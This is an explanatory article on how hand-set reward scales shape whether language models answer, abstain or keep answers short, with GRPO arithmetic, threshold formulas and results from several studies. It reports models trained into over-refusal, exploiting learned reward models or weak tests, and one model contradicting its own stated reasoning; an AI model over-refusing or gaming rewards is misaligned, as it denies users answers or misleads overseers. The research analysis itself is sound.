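# Hand-set reward scales for training language models to answer, abstain and keep answers short

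## How a table of rewards becomes a preference

In reinforcement learning, one stage of a language model's training, the model writes responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the kinds of response with high rewards become more likely. When questions have known answers, a developer can set the rewards by hand in a table called a reward scale. For example, a correct answer might get 1, a correct but wordy one 0.7, "I don't know" 0.2, and a wrong answer −1.

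Few people would dispute the order of those entries, but the distances between them are harder to settle. They also matter more, because a model that is unsure of its answer must gamble between the highest reward and the lowest. The distances imply how sure the model should be before it answers, and how much accuracy it should give up to be brief. Interest in them has grown with concern about hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, report that researchers increasingly recommend scales that penalize errors as a remedy for hallucination.

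### Ways of not answering

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure or because the question has no answer. A hedged response, such as "Probably Canberra, though I'm not certain", expresses doubt but still gives an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. Refusal is the broader term for declining to answer for any reason, and over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly.

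Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 72 right has 80% coverage, 90% accuracy on the questions it attempted and 72% accuracy on the whole set. Abstaining on the least reliable answers can raise accuracy on attempted questions while lowering it on the whole set, because some of those answers would have been right.

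A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right on 30% of questions and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

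### From sampled responses to an update

Training starts from a model that can already write passable answers. For each question, the algorithm draws several responses, which differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Each response then receives a reward, which is called verifiable if a program or a reference answer can determine it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, and some developers give partial credit based on the share that pass.

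The algorithm next computes the change to the model's parameters that would make a given response more probable, and multiplies that change by the advantage, a number expressing how good the response was. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method on which much of the later work relies, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of roughly the same size as the model to predict rewards, and then compares each response with the prediction. GRPO does away with the second network and compares each response with its siblings:

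advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The original experiment used a group of 64 responses for each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The rewards came from a learned model, but the arithmetic is the same for a hand-set table.

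In an invented example, a model responds to one question eight times. Four responses are correct, two are wrong and two say "I don't know". The advantages below are each response's reward minus the group's mean reward, before the division.

| Response | Count | Reward if an error costs 1 | Advantage | Reward if an error costs 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
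| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 2 | −1 | −1.25 | −3 | −2.75 |

Dividing by the standard deviation (0.83 in the first case, 1.64 in the second) rescales the advantages without changing any sign. The eight responses are the same in both cases, but the update makes "I don't know" less likely on this question with the milder penalty and more likely with the heavier one. Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean is below 0. The mean depends on how often the attempted answers were right. Here four of the six were right, which puts the mean above 0 when the penalty for an error is 1 and below 0 when it is 3.

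If all eight responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update for that question. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. If the model never says "I don't know" in training, the reward for abstaining has no effect, however high it is. Every token in a response also gets the same advantage, so when a long answer goes wrong in its last line, the sound opening is penalized as much as the faulty end.

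Many training runs add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of that model and measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training then maximizes

average reward − beta × divergence from the starting model

where beta is the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04. The anchor became standard when rewards came from learned models of human preference, since a model that wanders far enough will find responses that score well only because the reward model is mistaken. With verifiable rewards this danger is smaller. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have turned the anchor off altogether, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics under a rule-based grader, omits it too.

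### The answering threshold

Suppose an ideal agent, one that always takes the option with the highest average reward. Let q be the probability that its best answer to a question is correct. Answering earns, on average,

q × correct + (1 − q) × wrong

and abstaining earns the abstention reward for certain. Answering is the better option when the first quantity exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in q gives the answering threshold:

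t = (abstain − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

The agent answers when q is above t and abstains when it is below. The numerator is how much more reward the agent gets for abstaining than for a wrong answer, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst rewards. The formula holds for any three rewards, provided that the one for abstaining lies between the other two.

The most common three-value scale, the ternary reward, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −lambda for an error, where lambda is the error penalty. Putting these values into the formula gives t = lambda / (1 + lambda). Che and colleagues get the same result from the average score for answering, (1 + lambda)q − lambda, which is zero when q = t.

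| Lambda | Answering threshold | Average reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

With lambda at 0, any guess with some chance of being right beats an abstention. As lambda rises, the threshold climbs more and more slowly. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 requires tripling the penalty, from 3 to 9, and raising it to 0.99 would require a lambda of 99. Lambda is easiest to read as betting odds. At lambda = 3, the agent answers when the odds of being right are better than 3 to 1.

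On a yes-or-no question, the best guess is right at least half the time, so abstaining is never the better choice when lambda is 1. A developer who wants the model to abstain on such questions has to set lambda above 1.

### Chow's rule

This calculation is much older than language models. Engineers building machines to read printed characters had to decide when a machine should leave an unclear character for a person to read. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and sought the system with the lowest expected loss. In 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, stated the rule now named after Chow, which rejects an observation when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The best threshold depends on the relative penalties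 for error and rejection.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the work that followed, states the rule in terms of three costs, one each for a correct prediction, a rejection and an error. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same threshold formula applies. If a correct prediction costs 0, an error 1 and a rejection c, the threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier should predict only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. This threshold corresponds to a lambda of 4 on the ternary scale. The paper also points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A three-value scale therefore rewards an estimate for being on the right side of the threshold but gives no extra reward for greater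 precision.

The older work gives an upper bound on how much abstaining a scale can justify. An ideal agent abstains only where its best answer has at least a 1 − t chance of being wrong. The share of questions it declines, multiplied by 1 − t, therefore cannot exceed the error rate it would have if it had to answer everything. Hellman and Raviv derive this inequality for two classes, but the reasoning holds for any number. For example, when lambda is 3, 1 − t is 0.25. If a model would get 10% of questions wrong when forced to answer them all, the scale justifies abstaining on at most 40% of them. A trained model that declines 60% is abstaining too often by the standard of its own reward scale.

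Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that if a classifier's estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, no single threshold corrects both errors. They tried separate thresholds for five kinds of farmland in remote-sensing images of an area in England, and got better accuracy than with a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. The comparison slightly favours their method, since they chose the thresholds on the test images and five adjustable numbers will fit a test set better than one. The argument against a single threshold still holds, and it applies directly to a language model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography. The threshold is the right cut-off for the true probability of being correct,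 but it has to be applied to the model's estimate.

### A scale with four levels

A developer who also wants short answers can add a reward level for them. In the invented scale from the opening of this section, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer 0.7, an abstention 0.2, and a wrong answer of any length −1.

Under the threshold formula, a brief answer has a higher average reward than abstaining when its chance of being right exceeds (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 60%. For a long answer, the threshold is (0.2 + 1) / (0.7 + 1), or about 71%. Let b be the chance that the brief answer is right and l the chance that the long one is. Their average rewards are 2b − 1 and 1.7l − 1, so the brief answer has the higher average reward when b is more than 0.85 times l.

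| Chance the brief answer is right | Chance the long answer is right | Average reward, brief | Average reward, long | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.53 | Brief answer |
| 70% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 | Long answer |
| 58% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.19 | Abstain (0.20) |

It would be natural to look at the 0.7 and conclude that this scale trades away 30% of accuracy for brevity. In fact it trades away 15%. A model whose long answer has a 90% chance of being right should switch to the brief one only if that has a better chance than 76.5%. The reason is that the length discount of 0.3 has to be set against the whole distance between a brief correct answer and a wrong one, which is 2. Change the penalty for errors and the price of brevity changes with it, even if the developer leaves both entries for correct answers alone. With errors at −3, for instance, the brief answer needs 92.5%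 of the long one's chance of being right; with errors at 0, it needs 70%. (Developers can also charge for length token by token, without a single step between brief and long.)

### What rescaling changes

Adding 1 to every entry in that table and halving the results gives a scale of 1 for a brief correct answer, 0.85 for a long one, 0.6 for abstaining and 0 for an error. An ideal agent makes the same choices under both scales, because every comparison involves only differences between rewards. Adding a constant leaves those differences unchanged, and multiplying scales them all in the same proportion. The multiplier must be positive, since a negative one would reverse the order of the rewards. The constant must be added to every entry, since a bonus for correct answers alone would change how they compare with abstaining and with errors.

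The rescaled version is also easier to read. With an error at 0 and the best outcome at 1, the reward for abstaining (0.6) is the probability of being correct above which a brief answer beats abstaining. The reward for a long correct answer (0.85) is the ratio of the brief answer's probability of being correct to the long answer's at which the two break even. Penalizing errors is therefore equivalent to rewarding abstentions. A scale of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error gives an ideal agent the same preferences as one of 1, 0.75 and 0.

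Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in training either. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which rises by the same constant. Lambert gives the general result that subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, the baseline's contributions to the update average to zero.

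Multiplication is another matter once the KL anchor is present. The anchor weighs reward against drift, so doubling every reward while leaving beta alone has the same effect on that balance as halving beta. Che and colleagues give a formula for a simplified model that can adjust its behaviour on each question separately. At the point where reward and anchor balance, the log-odds of answering (the logarithm of the chance of answering divided by the chance of abstaining) are

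starting log-odds + average gain from answering / beta

A model might begin by answering a certain question 88% of the time, with a 60% chance of being right when it answers. If lambda is 3 and beta is 0.04, the average gain from answering is −0.6. Dividing by beta gives −15, which moves the log-odds of answering from about 2 to −13, so the model ends up answering roughly twice in a million attempts. If every reward is divided by ten, the threshold is still 0.75 and abstaining is still the right choice, but the shift is only −1.5 and the model ends up answering 62% of the time.

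GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the anchor is a separate term, as it was in *DeepSeekMath*, multiplying every reward by the same number therefore doesn't change the rewards' weight relative to the anchor. Lambert notes that some variants leave out the division, and in those the size of the rewards matters again. According to Che and colleagues, the division and the anchor can also each distort the threshold that a model learns.

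### Why a ranking is not enough

Much of the training of language models uses no table. In preference-based training, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, itself a neural network, then learns to give higher scores to the responses people chose. Its usual training loss, as Lambert writes it, is

−log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

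where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each label supplies only the information that one response beat another. Suppose every labeller puts a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. A scale of 1, 0.9 and 0 fits those labels, and so does a scale of 1, 0.1 and 0. An ideal agent facing the first answers only when it is more than 90% sure, while one facing the second answers at anything above 10%.

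Under this loss, the gap between two responses' fitted scores reflects how consistently labellers prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 90% of them prefer it, the gap is about 2.2, and if 99% do, it is about 4.6. A clumsy sentence that every labeller notices can therefore produce a wider gap than a dangerous factual error that half of them miss. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He said the reward model OpenAI then used predicted which of two answers was better but not how much better, so it could not teach a model when to answer and when to express uncertainty.

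People can supply the missing distance if they are asked a question that involves risk. Someone who is equally happy with "I don't know" and an answer that has a 75% chance of being right has, in effect, chosen a lambda of 3.

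## The case for paying only for correct answers

A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the developer doesn't have to set a penalty for errors. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as a standard way to improve language models, and lists the typical rewards as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. If an abstention counts as incorrect, the choice between 0 and −1 doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, because it only rescales the rewards.

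### What the binary reward achieved

The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code was scored against test cases. A second reward of equal weight depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags.

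R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though it received no reward for either.

DeepSeek chose rules over a learned reward model because it had seen models exploit learned ones during long training runs, and because retraining a reward model requires substantial resources. It later used a preference model for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since more steps risked the same exploitation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general case for verifiable rewards, arguing that with a deterministic checker, the only remaining failure is a response that passes the check without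 being correct, such as code that passes weak tests. However, the method covers only what a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it could not easily tell whether they were correct.

Researchers still train models by rewarding only correct answers. *ReSyn* (2026) generates artificial reasoning tasks along with programs that check the solutions, and gives a reward of 1 if the checker accepts a solution and 0 if it doesn't.

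Researchers disagree somewhat about what the gains consist of. Plyusov and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, since the model before training sometimes solves as many problems or more if it gets enough attempts. They also cite studies in which longer training extended the range of problems the model could solve. In either case, a user who asks only once benefits from a more reliable first attempt.

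### Why refusing earns nothing

At the start of training, a model fails most hard problems. It can improve on them only if some of its attempts succeed, because otherwise GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer, but that chance falls to zero if the model abstains all 16 times.

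An error penalty could have discouraged R1-Zero from answering most problems early in training. Its starting average on AIME was 15.6%. A model with that average can have an even chance or better on at most 31% of the problems, since a larger share would push the average up. On the ternary scale with lambda at 1, an ideal agent with that record would decline at least 69% of them. AIME was used for testing, not training, but DeepSeek's training problems also included competition mathematics.

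In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for a verdict that no checker can confirm. If a model says a program is buggy and supplies an input on which it fails, a test can confirm the verdict, but no test can confirm that a program is correct. "I don't know" can't be confirmed either, since no checker can establish that the model didn't know. If an unconfirmable verdict always earns b, and an attempt at a confirmable one succeeds with probability p and then earns r, attempting earns more on average when pr is greater than b.

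Small models were trained in seven settings, one of which rewarded "I don't know" on school mathematics. In some runs the model collapsed, meaning it all but stopped making attempts. This never happened when the accuracy of its attempts times the reward for a correct answer (pr) was above the reward for not attempting (b), but it did happen when pr was far enough below b. The model in the mathematics setting was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so when a correct answer earns 1, pr equals b at an abstention reward of about 0.7.

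On a logic task where a program could check a proof of either verdict, Bottman and Oblomkov also tried rewarding only valid proofs. The models then gave the honest verdict in 90–99.5% of the cases where a bluff was possible, and their success rate rose, in one case from 66% to 77%. This training also protected the model later. All three runs from the improved model survived a reward for unproved verdicts that none of the three runs from the original model survived. A developer might therefore reward only correct answers at first and add a reward for abstaining once the model is good at the task, although the experiment tested this order only on logic problems.

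### A threshold of zero

A binary reward is the ternary scale with lambda set to 0, so its answering threshold is 0 and even a blind guess is worth making. DeepSeek's training data included science questions with four to eight options. On a four-option question, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0.

The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.25, so the abstentions and the errors get the same negative advantage. If no response is correct, every advantage is zero and the update doesn't discourage the wrong answers. A binary reward therefore discourages abstaining on questions the model sometimes gets right, and has no direct effect on questions it never gets right. Because the same parameters produce the answers to both kinds of question, training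 on the first kind can also make the model abstain less on the second.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the fullest version of this objection. Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that some errors would follow even if the text contained none. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of plausible errors picked at random. The model sorts them by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The bound they prove is, in words,

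rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − miscalibration

The last two terms are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities fit the training text. Sorting mistakes are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

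Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that binary grading works against this. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the possible answers. A model that always guesses, like a student bluffing in an exam, will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, only if it knew it, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. None was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

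They also looked at ten evaluations that influential leaderboards use, including the software-engineering test SWE-bench and the academic test Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. As they read its rubric, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also finds no reward for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks.

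*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out, however, that changing a benchmark's scoring directly changes the training reward only where the benchmark is also used as training data. Elsewhere, the argument depends on developers choosing training methods that raise their benchmark scores. That is plausible, but the survey of benchmarks does not measure it.

### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of the training reward. They trained four open models on about 40,000 answerable competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In each prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as ones missing a necessary number.

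On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% after it. The other three models ended at 0 or 1%. Refusals also fell on the other two unanswerable sets, and the largest reported reductions were more than 80%. None of the models refused especially often before training, so a large proportional fall can be a modest one in percentage points.

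As a remedy, they tried keeping the two-value reward but replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on MATH-500, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
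| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |

Accuracy fell more on some other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 90% to 85% on school word problems, and three of the models lost between 7 and 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The 10% mix had hardly any effect on the smallest model, which refused reliably only when the mix was raised to 30%.

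These results partly support the binary reward, since better data repaired most of the damage without a new entry in the reward table. But better data addresses defective questions, not sound ones that the model is likely to get wrong. Let a be the chance that a question has no answer, and q the chance that the model would be right if it has one. Refusing earns a on average, and answering earns (1 − a)q. If the model can identify a question as sound, a is 0 and it should still guess, even when q is small.

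A model that cannot tell defective questions from hard ones does best to refuse whenever q is below about 11% if 10% of the problems are unanswerable. If half are unanswerable, it never does better by answering. This may help explain why accuracy on answerable questions tended to fall as Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25% when that share reached half.

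They also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, and read this as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable tests are mathematical, so the results don't rule out that the model simply learned to refuse factual questions. Some of the training signal was also wrong, because about 13% of the modified problems in a hand-checked sample were not proper unanswerable questions.

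### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the lambda that makes t the threshold for answering. For t = 0.75 it is 3, which the paper misprints as 2. Setting t to 0 restores binary grading. Several national exams use or have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

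Error penalties were already common in research on hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the instructions, so the model can act on it, and applied in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on rather than in another specialized test.

One argument against rewarding abstention over wrong answers is that people usually ask questions because they want answers. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in ten seconds loses little if it fails, and may prefer a 30% chance of success to a refusal. Shi and colleagues themselves warn that a model that refuses too often could keep people from correct answers. The argument is weaker when answers are hard to check. A patient asking about a drug dose can't safely test the answer, but a binary reward treats the patient's question and the programmer's alike. It also gives a lucky guess the same reward whether the model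 expresses confidence or hesitation, so the model has no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They reply that the thresholds can be "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as each question states its own. A model that follows instructions well could then score best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty.

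This is a good answer for a benchmark. It works less well for a training run with one unstated lambda, because the developer's choice of lambda affects how cautious the model is with every user. Even with stated thresholds, someone has to choose a default for users who don't give one. Training also may not produce the intended behaviour, since Che and colleagues find that a model trained with an error penalty can drift towards refusing everything.

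### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that models take without search tools. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources in fields where people use language models for work. A correct answer counts +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The total runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

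Under this scoring, a less accurate model can outrank a more accurate one. A hypothetical model that answers every question and gets 57% right scores 57 − 43 = 14. Another that gets 40% right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on the rest scores 40 − 10 = 30.

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model at 57%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it doesn't get right. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, so the most accurate model was not the one most likely to abstain when it didn't know.

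In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so its scores should not be compared with the spring figures. Across the 86 models it had tested at the launch, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, which gives little sign that some developers gained an advantage by training on the public ones.

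## The case for a fixed price on errors

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer when it grades finished models. A developer can make the same deduction during training, and several research groups think developers should. They think it is better to choose a fixed penalty for errors and include it in the reward scale than to leave the penalty at zero.

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) worked on systems that answer questions from knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. They judged the usual performance measures inadequate for real applications and trained with a ternary reward, which scored declining to answer differently from answering wrongly. Precision rose, and the system lost few answers.

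### Why the price belongs in training

In his April 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman argued for reinforcement learning because he expected it to teach a model the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. Examples of people admitting ignorance will teach a model the phrases but not when to use them, because that depends on what the model knows, and the people who write the examples usually can't tell. The Decoder reports his example of a training question that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer, "Solo". This trains a model to recall a fact if it already knows the film, but to make up an answer if it has never come across it.

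Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how the rewards affect that boundary. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU and on the short factual questions of TriviaQA. Under both of their reward scales a correct answer earned 2 and an error lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 under the first scale and earned 0 under the second. The threshold formula gives

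first scale: (−3 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0

second scale: (0 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.6

so an ideal agent always answers under the first and wants to be 60% sure under the second, which is equivalent to a lambda of 1.5. A blind guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 on average. That beats −3 but not 0.

Kang and colleagues sorted the test questions by how badly the model had done on them before this training. On familiar questions, both versions favoured the correct answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first version increasingly guessed at random and the second increasingly abstained. Kang and colleagues argue that when the model has nothing to go on, it falls back on a learned default, which is whatever response gets the highest average reward across all the unfamiliar questions in training. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty for an error changes the default. It can't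 show that the switch comes at 60%, because the two thresholds are so far apart that a much cruder response to the rewards would produce the same pattern.

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt is simpler than training, but it did not get any of the 11 models tested in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) to abstain even once on 1,273 medical exam questions. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, listed the points for each outcome and told the model to maximize its expected score. The penalty for an error was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt mentioned no penalty. The models never abstained under the control prompt either, and their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages about −5 per question, while a model that always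 abstains gets 0.

On school mathematics, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, identified a problem as ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the penalty, and then submitted a wrong number. The penalties did have some effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100 per error. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the test doesn't show how newer ones behave.

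In the same work, Mohamadi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that better isolates the effect of training. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had learned the answer format but had not yet been trained with any penalty. Raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 slightly lowered its abstention rate on medical questions, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have raised it. They then trained one copy of the model with each penalty. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 46% of the questions, and the copy trained with a penalty of 5 abstained on 93%.

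### When an error costs what a correct answer earns

The simplest penalty for an error is 1, which puts the answering threshold at 50%. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this penalty to train several open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, both with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained other copies with a binary reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The averages below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, over all four test sets.

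| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitating reference answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| The same, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model never got right | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The second row fits Schulman's warning, since imitation raised the error rate. The binary reward produced the most correct answers. The ternary reward produced 7.8 points fewer correct answers but also 28.9 points fewer errors. The ratio of these differences is 0.27, so the ternary model is better for any user who minds an error more than about a quarter as much as they value a correct answer.

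This ratio is a fairer test than Wei and colleagues' headline measure, truthfulness. They define truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the ternary reward. A model trained to maximize that reward should score higher on truthfulness than one that wasn't, and it does, by 25.6 to 4.5.

On a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time. The model trained with the ternary reward was wrong on 15.5% and abstained on the other 84.5%. A model that refused every question would have done better on this subset, so accuracy on the full benchmark matters too. The ternary model answered 56.6% of all CRAG questions correctly, up from 48.8% before training, though the binary model reached 60.3%.

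When no response in a GRPO group is correct, the binary reward produces no update, but the ternary reward favours abstaining. Wei and colleagues found that, as training with the ternary reward went on, abstentions became more common in these groups and less common in groups with at least one correct response.

With a fixed price on errors, the developer also doesn't need to find out in advance what the model knows. Wei and colleagues tried to find this out by drawing 256 responses to each training question and marking the question as unknown if none was correct. They then gave abstentions on those questions the full reward of 1. Adding this to the ternary scale lowered the average score slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list of unknown questions going out of date as the model improves.

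The ternary model refused some questions it should have attempted. CRAG includes comparison questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. If one of the two must be right, abstaining gains nothing when the penalty for an error is 1, as with any yes-or-no question. The model abstained on 14.6% of these comparisons, but its error rate on them still fell from 40% to 17%, mostly because it chose the right candidate more often.

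### The same price on different models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) applied the same penalty to two small models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. Mohamadi and colleagues applied it to MedMCQA and to the harder problems in the MATH set. The comparison models in the table below were trained with errors penalized no more than abstentions, except in the last two rows, where they are untrained models that had no option to abstain.

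| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Comparison model, correct | Comparison model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 88.5% | 11.4% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
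| Jha and colleagues: Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | 15% | 6% | 78% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Jha and colleagues: Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The share of abstentions ranges from 6% to 78% under the same penalty for errors. Some of that spread is appropriate, because a model that gets half the questions wrong has many more questions below the 50% threshold than one that gets a tenth wrong.

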